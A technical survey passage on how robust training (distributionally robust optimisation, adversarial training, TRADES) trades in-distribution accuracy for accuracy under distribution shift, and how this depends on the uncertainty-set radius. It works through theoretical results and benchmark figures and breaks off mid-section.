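# The trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in robust training, and how it depends on the size of the uncertainty set

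## What robust training optimises and how its accuracy is measured

Robust training methods in machine learning fit a model to the worst case within a set of allowed changes to its data, whereas ordinary training fits the model to the data as they are. The allowed changes may be small alterations to single inputs, such as faint noise in a photograph, or changes in how often different kinds of example appear. Robust training often makes a model more accurate when the data change in one of the allowed ways, and less accurate when the data do not change. The size of both effects depends on the size of the set. Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of accuracy and whether it can be avoided.

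### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Suppose training examples come from a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, such as a photograph of a bird and its species. In-distribution (ID) accuracy, also called standard, clean or natural accuracy, is the share of correct predictions on new examples from $P$. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on examples from some other distribution $Q$. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) describes two common ways $Q$ can differ from $P$. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. In a label shift, the distribution of labels changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given label stays the same.

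A model has one ID accuracy but a separate OOD accuracy for every other distribution, so an OOD figure means little unless the shift is specified. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. A network with ordinary training reached 97.3% ID accuracy on it, but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so once the backgrounds change.

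Robust accuracy is a special kind of accuracy under shift, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an imaginary adversary who knows the model has made the most harmful change within a fixed limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) describes the usual pattern, in which adversarial training raises robust accuracy, often at the expense of standard accuracy.

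### The min-max objective

Training needs a loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on one example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, picks the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Robust training solves a two-level problem instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}_\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

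Here $\mathcal{U}_\rho$ is the uncertainty set, a collection of distributions around the training distribution, and the radius $\rho$ is its size. The inner step finds the distribution in the set on which the current model has the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the model to lower that loss. Robust training over a set of distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the method to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

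At radius zero, the uncertainty set contains only the training distribution, and the problem becomes ERM. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that one common type of set, when its radius is large enough, includes distributions that put all their weight on a single scenario. Training then optimises for the worst possible scenario, however improbable.

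Each larger uncertainty set contains all the smaller ones, so enlarging the set cannot lower a fixed model's worst-case loss. Since this holds for every model, the best achievable worst-case loss cannot fall either. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write a model's worst-case loss as its loss on the training distribution plus a term that starts at zero and grows with the radius. One model can therefore have a lower worst-case loss than another at small radii but a higher one at large radii, and robust training will switch from favouring the first to favouring the second where the two curves cross. These results do not determine how ID accuracy, or accuracy on any one shift, changes as the radius grows.

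Robust training minimises a loss, which can rank models differently from accuracy. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which rises as the probability a model gives the correct label falls. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that worst-case loss and robust accuracy always rank models the same way only if the loss is, in effect, a count of errors. Cross-entropy can give a different ranking even with two classes. Suppose that under attack one model always gives the correct label 51% probability. It makes no errors, and its average loss is 0.67. A second model gives the correct label 49% probability on nine inputs in ten and nearly 100% on the tenth. It is wrong on nine inputs in ten, yet its average loss is lower, at 0.64. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained image classifiers on which the two rankings disagree. Some part of any measured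 trade-off may come from this mismatch.

### Kinds of uncertainty set

The oldest set in deep learning is a small ball around each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

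The radius is now $\varepsilon$, the largest allowed size of the change $\delta$ that the adversary makes to an input. Mądry and colleagues used a norm that limits each pixel separately. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a common setting for small colour photographs, no pixel value may move by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Finding the exact worst change for a neural network is usually infeasible, so they approximated it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back into the ball if it has left. The outer step then trains on the altered input. A published robust accuracy from such a search is an upper bound, because a better search might find changes that the first one missed.

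A Wasserstein ball generalises this. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort it takes to turn one into the other by moving probability from place to place:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are an example before and after the move, $d$ is the distance between them, and $\pi$ ranges over the possible plans for moving the mass. In work on classifiers the plans normally have to leave labels alone. As $p$ goes to infinity the limit applies to every example separately, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proves that the worst case over such a ball equals the objective of adversarial training. For finite $p$ the limit applies only on average. Take 100 images and a radius of 0.01. With $p=\infty$ no image may move further than 0.01; with $p=1$ the adversary may move one image by a full unit and leave the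 other 99 where they are. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, who work with $p=2$, point out that such an adversary can save its budget on images the model already gets wrong and spend it on those far from the decision boundary.

An f-divergence ball works by reweighting alone. It contains every $Q$ with

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(dQ/dP)\big] \le \rho,$$

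where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ makes an example more or less common, and $f$ is a convex function that is zero when the factor is one. The adversary cannot alter a photograph. It can only make some photographs count for more, and Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, show that it raises the weight of examples with above-average loss. This puts some shifts permanently out of reach. For choices of $f$ such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) observes, the ball leaves out any distribution with mass where the training distribution has none. If $P$ includes no birds in snow, no radius will bring snow into the set.

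A limiting case of the reweighting ball has an easy reading. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a set made up of all subpopulations that account for at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst-case loss is the average loss over the tenth of the population that the model serves worst. (Reweighting sets also have an equivalent dual form, which makes them practical to compute.)

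Group DRO needs more prior knowledge, because the modeller must name the groups in advance. The uncertainty set consists of all mixtures $\sum_g q_g P_g$ of the group distributions $P_g$, with non-negative weights $q_g$ that sum to one. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group, and the objective becomes the loss on that group. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, the smallest of which is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. The uncertainty set has no radius to tune because it includes every mixture of the groups.

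Radii of different kinds of uncertainty set have no common unit. A radius of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in pixel intensity and an f-divergence radius of 0.1 do not correspond to equally large shifts, and one can compare them only through their effects on a model.

### Shrinking and fixed radii

Two different worries lead people to choose a positive radius. Blanchet and colleagues separate them. A finite sample differs from $P$ by chance, so a model can overfit it; and the data on which the model finally runs may come from some distribution other than $P$. (Errors in the training data themselves are a third problem, which belongs to the older field of robust statistics.)

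When robust training is meant to protect against sampling error, the radius should shrink as data accumulate. For f-divergence sets, the usual choice is $\rho/n$, with $\rho$ fixed and $n$ the number of examples. The robust and ERM models then converge to the same answer, and any difference in their ID accuracy disappears. Robust training used this way is a form of regularisation against overfitting.

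The radius has to stay fixed to protect against a real shift, because more data from $P$ do not bring the deployment distribution any closer. Duchi and Namkoong distinguish their fixed radius from the $\rho/n$ used in earlier work on this basis. With a fixed radius, the robust model converges to the best model for the worst case around $P$. This may differ from the best model for $P$ itself, and if it does, the robust model can have lower ID accuracy even with unlimited data. Duchi and Namkoong also show a case where the two are the same. In linear regression where the model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the ordinary solution is also the robust one at every radius.

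Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, note that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes them results about overfitting rather than shifts of any real size. Even then, for a Wasserstein ball around the sample to contain $P$, the radius must in general shrink no faster than about $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, where $n$ is the sample size. In ten dimensions, halving the radius therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much data.

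### Three meanings of accuracy under shift

A claim that a method "improves accuracy under shift" can refer to the worst case inside the uncertainty set, to one particular shift inside it, or to a real shift that may lie outside it. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

Robust training optimises performance in the worst case within the uncertainty set. Robust accuracy measures this worst-case performance, so a method that doesn't improve it at the radius used in training has failed at what it was designed to do.

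The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under any distribution in the uncertainty set. But ERM may still have a lower loss on a given distribution in the set, and Duchi and Namkoong state that their formulation does not guarantee an improvement over ERM on shifts other than the worst one.

The worst-case loss over the uncertainty set does not bound the loss on distributions outside it. Li and colleagues give a separate bound for a given target distribution when the set is a Wasserstein ball and the loss changes smoothly enough with the data. One term is proportional to the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball, so it shrinks as the ball grows. Another term, the price of robustness, rises as the ball grows, and the remaining terms do not depend on the radius. A ball that does not contain the target can therefore still help, but this upper bound cannot establish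 that it will.

In a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong, robust training helped on test distributions outside the uncertainty set. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with a tenth of the labels flipped, then rotated the true boundary between the classes in the test data. ERM had the lowest average loss with no rotation, and the most robust model had the lowest under large rotations. By direct calculation, that model's uncertainty set, centred on the true training distribution, reaches rotations of only about 39 degrees, while the tests went up to 180, so the theory does not guarantee the gain at large rotations. The simulation measured a loss that penalises confident errors more heavily, though, so it is not direct evidence that the robust model labelled more examples correctly.

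### An example with two classifiers

Suppose classifier A scores 95% on the training distribution and 60% on a shifted distribution, while classifier B scores 90% and 80%. Let the uncertainty set contain every mixture of the two distributions in which the shifted one contributes a fraction of at most $\rho$. Both classifiers do worst when the fraction is $\rho$, so A's worst-case accuracy is $95 - 35\rho$ percent and B's is $90 - 10\rho$ percent.

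| Largest shifted fraction ρ | A, worst case | B, worst case | Robust choice | ID accuracy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 90% | A | 95% |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 89% | A | 95% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 88% | either | 95% or 90% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 85% | B | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | B | 80% on shifted data, 90% ID |

Below $\rho = 0.2$, robust training produces the same model as ERM, so its ID and worst-case accuracy are the same too. Above 0.2, its ID accuracy is 5 points lower than ERM's, however large the uncertainty set. Its gain in worst-case accuracy over ERM grows with the set, from zero at 0.2 to 7.5 points at 0.5 and 20 points at 1.

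If the modeller trains with $\rho = 0.5$ but only a tenth of the real test data is shifted, the test distribution lies well inside the uncertainty set. B scores 89% on it, and A would have scored 91.5%. If the real data shift in a different way, the four numbers above do not determine which classifier is better.

The same calculation works for real networks trained on Waterbirds. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO, stopping early to prevent overfitting, scored 93.2% ID and 86.0% on its worst group, compared with 97.3% and 60.0% for the ordinary network. If up to a fraction $\rho$ of the test photographs comes from whichever group a network classifies least accurately, the robust network has higher worst-case accuracy when $\rho$ exceeds about 0.14, although its ID accuracy is 4.1 points lower.

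Both calculations compare only two models. A classifier C with 95% ID accuracy and 80% accuracy on the shifted data would do at least as well as A and B at every $\rho$, so choosing it would involve no trade-off. If C existed, A and B would lie off the Pareto curve, the set of accuracy pairs at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. Much of the disagreement about robust training is over whether such a classifier exists for the tasks people care about and, where it does, why training fails to find it.

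## The view that the trade-off lies in the task itself

For some tasks, researchers have proved that no classifier like C exists. Every classifier with high ID accuracy on these tasks does badly under attack, regardless of its form or training time. More data would not help, because the proofs hold even when the training distribution is fully known. If real data such as photographs resemble these tasks, better training methods will not recover the ID accuracy lost in robust training.

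### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known proof comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They made up a task with two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $d+1$ features per input:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

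The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the $d$ weak features is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$. If $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time.

But the noise in the weak features is independent, so it mostly cancels when a classifier averages them. The average has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ the standard deviation is 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The sign of the average then matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

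Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the same kind of limit as the per-pixel one for photographs. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the strong feature keeps its sign. But the adversary can push all the weak features against the label at once, and these pushes do not cancel as noise does, so the average moves by the full $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 2\eta$, the mean of every weak feature goes from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the opposite label.

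Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ID accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \qquad\text{when } \varepsilon\ge 2\eta.$$

One can follow the proof by counting conflicts between the two sources of evidence. Take $p = 0.95$. In unaltered data the weak features come from the distribution of the true label, so the strong feature conflicts with them on 5% of inputs, and on all of those the strong feature is wrong. After the attack, the weak features come from the distribution of the wrong label. The conflict now covers 95% of inputs, and on all of those the strong feature is right. A classifier has only the features to go on, so it must treat both kinds of conflict alike. If it follows the strong feature in a fraction $s$ of conflicts, it errs on $0.05s$ of unaltered inputs and is right on $0.95s$ of attacked ones. Each point of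 ID accuracy it gains by following the weak features therefore costs 19 points of robust accuracy. (A classifier could also score under attack by contradicting both sources when they agree, but this loses far more ID accuracy than it earns in robust accuracy.)

When $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ID accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ID accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% ID accuracy the bound is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

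The theorem covers every classifier, including ones that no training method would find. Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which classifier training finds when the classifier is linear, the loss is standard, the full distribution is available to learn from, and $\eta$ is slightly larger, at least $4/\sqrt d$. Ordinary training then reaches more than 99% ID accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero and reaches accuracy $p$ on both measures.

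### Where the cost begins

The theorem applies when $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, but the same task can also be studied at smaller radii. The table gives robust accuracy for $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$.

| ε | Average of weak features | Strong feature alone | Best combination for this ε | ID accuracy of that combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
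| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.025 | 69.1% | 95% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Suppose first that a classifier can only average the weak features or use the strong feature alone. The robust accuracy of the average falls to 95% near $\varepsilon = 0.0136$. Robust training switches to the strong feature at that point, much as it switched from classifier A to B, and ID accuracy drops by 4.9 points in a single step.

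A classifier can also combine the two. The best rule for a given $\varepsilon$ below $\eta$ follows the strong feature unless the average of the weak ones points the other way by more than

$$a=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2d(\eta-\varepsilon)}.$$

This cut-off grows with $\varepsilon$ and becomes infinite at $\varepsilon=\eta$, where the adversary can centre the weak features on zero for both labels, making them useless. Under this rule, ID accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster, by about a quarter of a point up to $\varepsilon=2\eta/3$ and by the remaining 4.7 points or so between there and $\eta$. So even the best possible robust classifier stops using the weak features at $\varepsilon=\eta$, half the radius in the theorem.

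Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same cut-off in real data. For a linear classifier, they expected a feature to help against an adversary roughly when its correlation with the label, $|\mathbb E[y x_i]|$, is at least $\varepsilon$; in the made-up task this correlation is $\eta$ for each weak feature. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also gave a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels then raised its ID accuracy and lowered its robustness. The mechanism is therefore real, at least for linear classifiers, but how much it matters for other models is less clear. On all ten digits, with the adversary again limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.2, their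 adversarially trained convolutional network had 92.9% robust accuracy and 99.0% ID accuracy, compared with 99.3% ID accuracy for the ordinary network.

### Ordinary error and boundary error

An attack can succeed in two ways. The classifier may already be wrong about the input, or it may be right but so close to its decision boundary that the adversary can push the input across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

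$$\text{robust error}=\text{ID error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier $f$ gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary.

This equation holds for every classifier, but it does not imply a trade-off by itself, since both terms on the right could be zero. A trade-off arises when the boundary cannot move away from some examples without crossing others. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which inputs lie evenly on a line from 0 to 1 and the label alternates in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and has no ID error, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of another stripe, so the classifier's boundary error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has no boundary. It misclassifies half of the inputs, with or without an attack, so its robust error is 50%,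 compared with 100% for the Bayes classifier.

It seems odd to prefer a constant answer to a rule that is always right. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) helps explain this by distinguishing robust accuracy from stability, the tendency of predictions to stay the same when the input changes. A constant classifier is perfectly stable, whatever its accuracy. For a classifier that is right less than half the time, greater stability lowers robust accuracy.

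One response is to change the definition of robust error. In the striped example, the adversary changes the input enough to change its true label, but the usual definition still counts only the old label as correct. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) proposes a loss that does not penalize such failures near the true boundary between classes. The Bayes classifier is optimal for this loss, so the conflict disappears. In one of the paper's examples, the Bayes classifier makes no ID errors, but the classifier with the lowest robust error under the usual definition has its boundary $\varepsilon$ away from the true one.

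This answers the striped example well but is less convincing for the task with one strong and many weak features. The attack also moves inputs across the boundary of the Bayes classifier in that task, so the new loss would not count the failures as errors. But if the weak features stand for faint patterns in a photograph that people don't notice, a user would still call the wrong answer a mistake.

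Zhang and colleagues turned their equation into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L(f(x),y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(f(x),f(x'))\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the network when a small change to the input changes its output, and does not use the label. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the importance of stability relative to ID accuracy at a fixed radius.

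They varied this weight on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255). Raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered ID accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered ID accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 points. On handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, raising it over the whole range lowered ID accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they left half the images in each training batch unaltered. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised ID accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% and lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

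Such figures are not necessarily points on a Pareto curve. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 1$, TRADES reached 88.6% ID accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, reached 87.3% and 47.0% under a comparable attack. A different loss improved both accuracies, so the older network cannot have been on the Pareto curve. A trade-off within one training method is therefore not enough to show that the trade-off lies in the task.

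### Pareto curves with unlimited data

For linear regression, the true Pareto curve is known exactly. The model predicts a number instead of a class, so squared error replaces accuracy. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that $y=\langle x,\theta_0\rangle+w$, where the features are independent standard Gaussians, $\theta_0$ is the vector of true coefficients and $w$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The adversary can move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

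A model with coefficients $\theta$ has ID error $\mathrm{SR}=\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. The most harmful attack moves $x$ along $\theta$, in whichever direction makes the existing error larger, and adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ to the size of that error. Up to a common scale factor, the worst-case error is

$$\mathrm{AR}=\mathrm{SR}+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt{\mathrm{SR}}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

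The true coefficients minimise SR, but smaller coefficients limit how much the adversary can change the prediction by perturbing the input. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every model on the Pareto curve has the form $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$, which shrinks all the true coefficients by the same factor.

They plot a case in which the noise and the coefficients both have size one and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. By their formula, the true model has an ID error of 1 and a worst-case error of 2.05. Shrinking its coefficients to 80% raises the ID error to 1.04 and lowers the worst-case error to 1.85. The lowest possible worst-case error, 1.76, requires shrinking them to about 52%, which raises the ID error to 1.23. Shrinking to 80% therefore achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction in worst-case error with only a sixth of the increase in ID error. This is because ID error rises with the square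 of the shrinkage, while worst-case error at first falls in proportion to it.

Without noise ($\sigma = 0$), there is no trade-off when $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$, because the true model is best on both measures under the formula. With any noise, every positive $\varepsilon$ produces a trade-off, though it can be very small.

Javanmard and colleagues also prove that models adversarially trained at different radii approach this Pareto curve as the number of examples per coefficient grows. Even unlimited data does not change the curve itself. With few examples, adversarial training can instead lower the ID error.

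Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, replace this adversary with one who shifts the whole distribution within a Wasserstein ball with $p = 2$. The worst-case error becomes

$$\mathrm{AR}=\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{SR}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

Expanding this gives the earlier formula with the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ replaced by 1. The new adversary does somewhat more damage at the same radius because its limit applies only on average, and it gains most where the model's error is large.

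Mehrabi and colleagues also found that a larger $\varepsilon$ made the Pareto curve longer, so that its two ends were further apart on both measures. Increasing the correlation between neighbouring features did not move the end with the lowest ID error, but at the other end it first raised both errors and then lowered them. In a two-layer network with a random first layer, which they studied for small $\varepsilon$, increasing the width from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both errors but did not shorten the curve.

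One of their settings is the task of separating two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ using a linear classifier. The trade-off disappears there if the noise is equally strong in every direction and the adversary's limit is on Euclidean distance. The Pareto curve shrinks to a single point because the classifier that points along $\mu$ is best on both measures. The noise and the attack both harm a classifier in proportion to the Euclidean length of its weights, so reducing the harm from one also reduces the harm from the other. The trade-off returns when the limit applies to each feature separately.

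The choice of limit matters just as much in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. An adversary has to move all 10,000 weak features by 0.03 to bring their average from 0.03 to zero, which is a Euclidean distance of 3. Bringing the strong feature to zero takes a distance of only 1. At a Euclidean radius of 1, the average still has 97.7% robust accuracy, while the strong feature has none. With the same data, the average now beats the strong feature on both standard and robust accuracy. Strictly speaking, the trade-off is a property of the task and the uncertainty set together.

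In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) extend the regression results to correlated features and to other ways of measuring the attack. For each attack strength, they derive a "free lunch" threshold on excess ID error, which is the ID error above the lowest possible. Some model at or above this threshold has the best achievable worst-case error, to within a constant factor. Requiring less excess ID error than this may mean giving up some robustness.

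### The theorem on linear transformers

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026), Kumano proves a similar result for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies a further example without any change to its parameters. It is adversarially trained beforehand on many other tasks. In each task the two classes are Gaussian with opposite means, and the tasks differ only by a random rotation.

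Kumano proves that, even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited labelled examples per task, the adversarially trained network has an ID error that exceeds the lowest possible by a constant $C>0$ whenever $\varepsilon > 0$ and a quantity $r$ is at least 2. This constant depends on $\varepsilon$ and the Gaussians but is the same for every task. If $r = 1$, there is no excess error at any radius the theorem covers.

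$r$ is the number of distinct noise variances among the directions in which the noise varies independently and the class means differ. Formally, it is the dimension of the space spanned by $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \Sigma^2\mu$ and so on, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. It is 1 if all features are equally noisy, and at least 2 if some informative features are noisier than others.

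The weights of the best classifier show why this matters. Without an adversary, a feature with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$ gets the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, so quiet features count for a lot. With an adversary, the best weight is

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero at $\varepsilon=0$ and grows with $\varepsilon$. When all the variances are equal, adding $\tau$ divides every weight by the same number and the predictions stay the same. When they differ, adding $\tau$ takes relatively more weight from the quiet features, and the resulting classifier is no longer the one with the highest ID accuracy.

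Suppose, for example, that one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The second predicts the label better, but an adversary who can move inputs by 0.2 can wipe out its signal. The Bayes classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first, and has 98.7% ID accuracy and 67.2% robust accuracy. The best robust classifier gives it about twice the weight of the first, and has 91.8% ID accuracy and 82.5% robust accuracy. The second feature is much like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, whose average is also accurate and easy to shift.

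Kumano shows that a network with at least $r$ layers approaches the highest robust accuracy that any function could achieve on these tasks, so the simplicity of the network does not explain the loss. The theorem assumes that all tasks share the same mean and covariance apart from the rotation, and that the attack is too small to cancel the difference between the class means.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention to sort photographs into two classes. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered ID accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while ID accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop smaller than the standard deviation between training runs.

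### Whether real data resemble these tasks

In each of these proofs, the information that remains after an attack does not fully determine the label. The strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, the regression has noise, and the Gaussian classes overlap. If $p = 1$ in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature scores 100% with or without an attack. They acknowledge that their task implicitly rules out a classifier that is both robust and very accurate. Their theorem shows that a trade-off can lie in the task, which some people had doubted, but it does not show that this is the case for photographs.

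Photographs may be different. People recognise objects in pictures just as well after every pixel has changed by 8 on the 0–255 scale, which suggests that the robust evidence is nearly sufficient. Despite their own result, Javanmard and colleagues think that many natural problems clearly have a predictor that is both optimal on ordinary data and highly robust. Dohmatob and Scetbon cite evidence that the classes in natural image datasets are well separated.

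Tsipras and colleagues give two answers to the argument from human vision. First, they argue that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of ID accuracy may depend on those features. Second, they suggest that current models may rely on brittle features even where a perfect robust classifier exists, and would then lose accuracy when robust training removes those features. This second answer may well be true, but it is inconsistent with the claim that the trade-off lies in the task. The trade-off would come from what the models learn, and a better method could remove it.

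The proofs also depend on requiring the classifier to withstand every allowed change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the lowest robust error with the lowest ordinary error for Gaussian data. Under this requirement, the gap between the two errors persists as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ if the classifier may fail on some fixed share of the changes, however small. The weaker requirement may be enough for random corruption, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare changes that cause errors.

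Even where robustness requires some loss of ID accuracy, the required loss may be smaller than that of a particular robust classifier. Several classifiers can tie for the highest robust accuracy, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which their ID accuracies differ, so choosing carefully among them would reduce the trade-off. In many of the paper's one-dimensional examples, the robust boundary is also close to the Bayes classifier's. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that when classifiers may take any shape, the distance between the two boundaries is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or of order $\varepsilon$ when the Bayes boundary is regular enough. This limits the loss of ID accuracy at small radii but does not rule it out.

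To determine whether the task itself forces a trade-off on a real dataset, one would need to know how the classes are distributed. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derives minimum robust errors that hold for every classifier and depend only on the geometry of the class distributions. Such a minimum would not prove a trade-off, because a single classifier might achieve both the minimum robust error and the lowest ID error. For photographs, nobody knows the class distributions well enough to calculate either error exactly.

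## The view that the cost comes from limited data

Even if some classifier is both accurate and robust on photographs, training may fail to find it. One explanation is that robust training needs more examples than ordinary training, and that with enough of them it would reach the same in-distribution accuracy.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, argued that the cost comes from limited data by comparing two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered ID accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. But both networks classified all their training images correctly, and the adversarially trained one did so even under attack. It lost accuracy only on new images, as one would expect if it had too few examples to learn from. They also doubt that the task is to blame, because of the argument from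 human vision.

### How correct extra data can raise the error

Adversarial training in effect adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a problem in which these copies reduce accuracy even though the labels remain correct. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie a small distance $\varepsilon$ above or below a whole number. Each output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise. The true function is therefore a staircase, and moving an input within its step doesn't change the correct output. The model is a flexible curve with a penalty on complexity, and it can represent the staircase.

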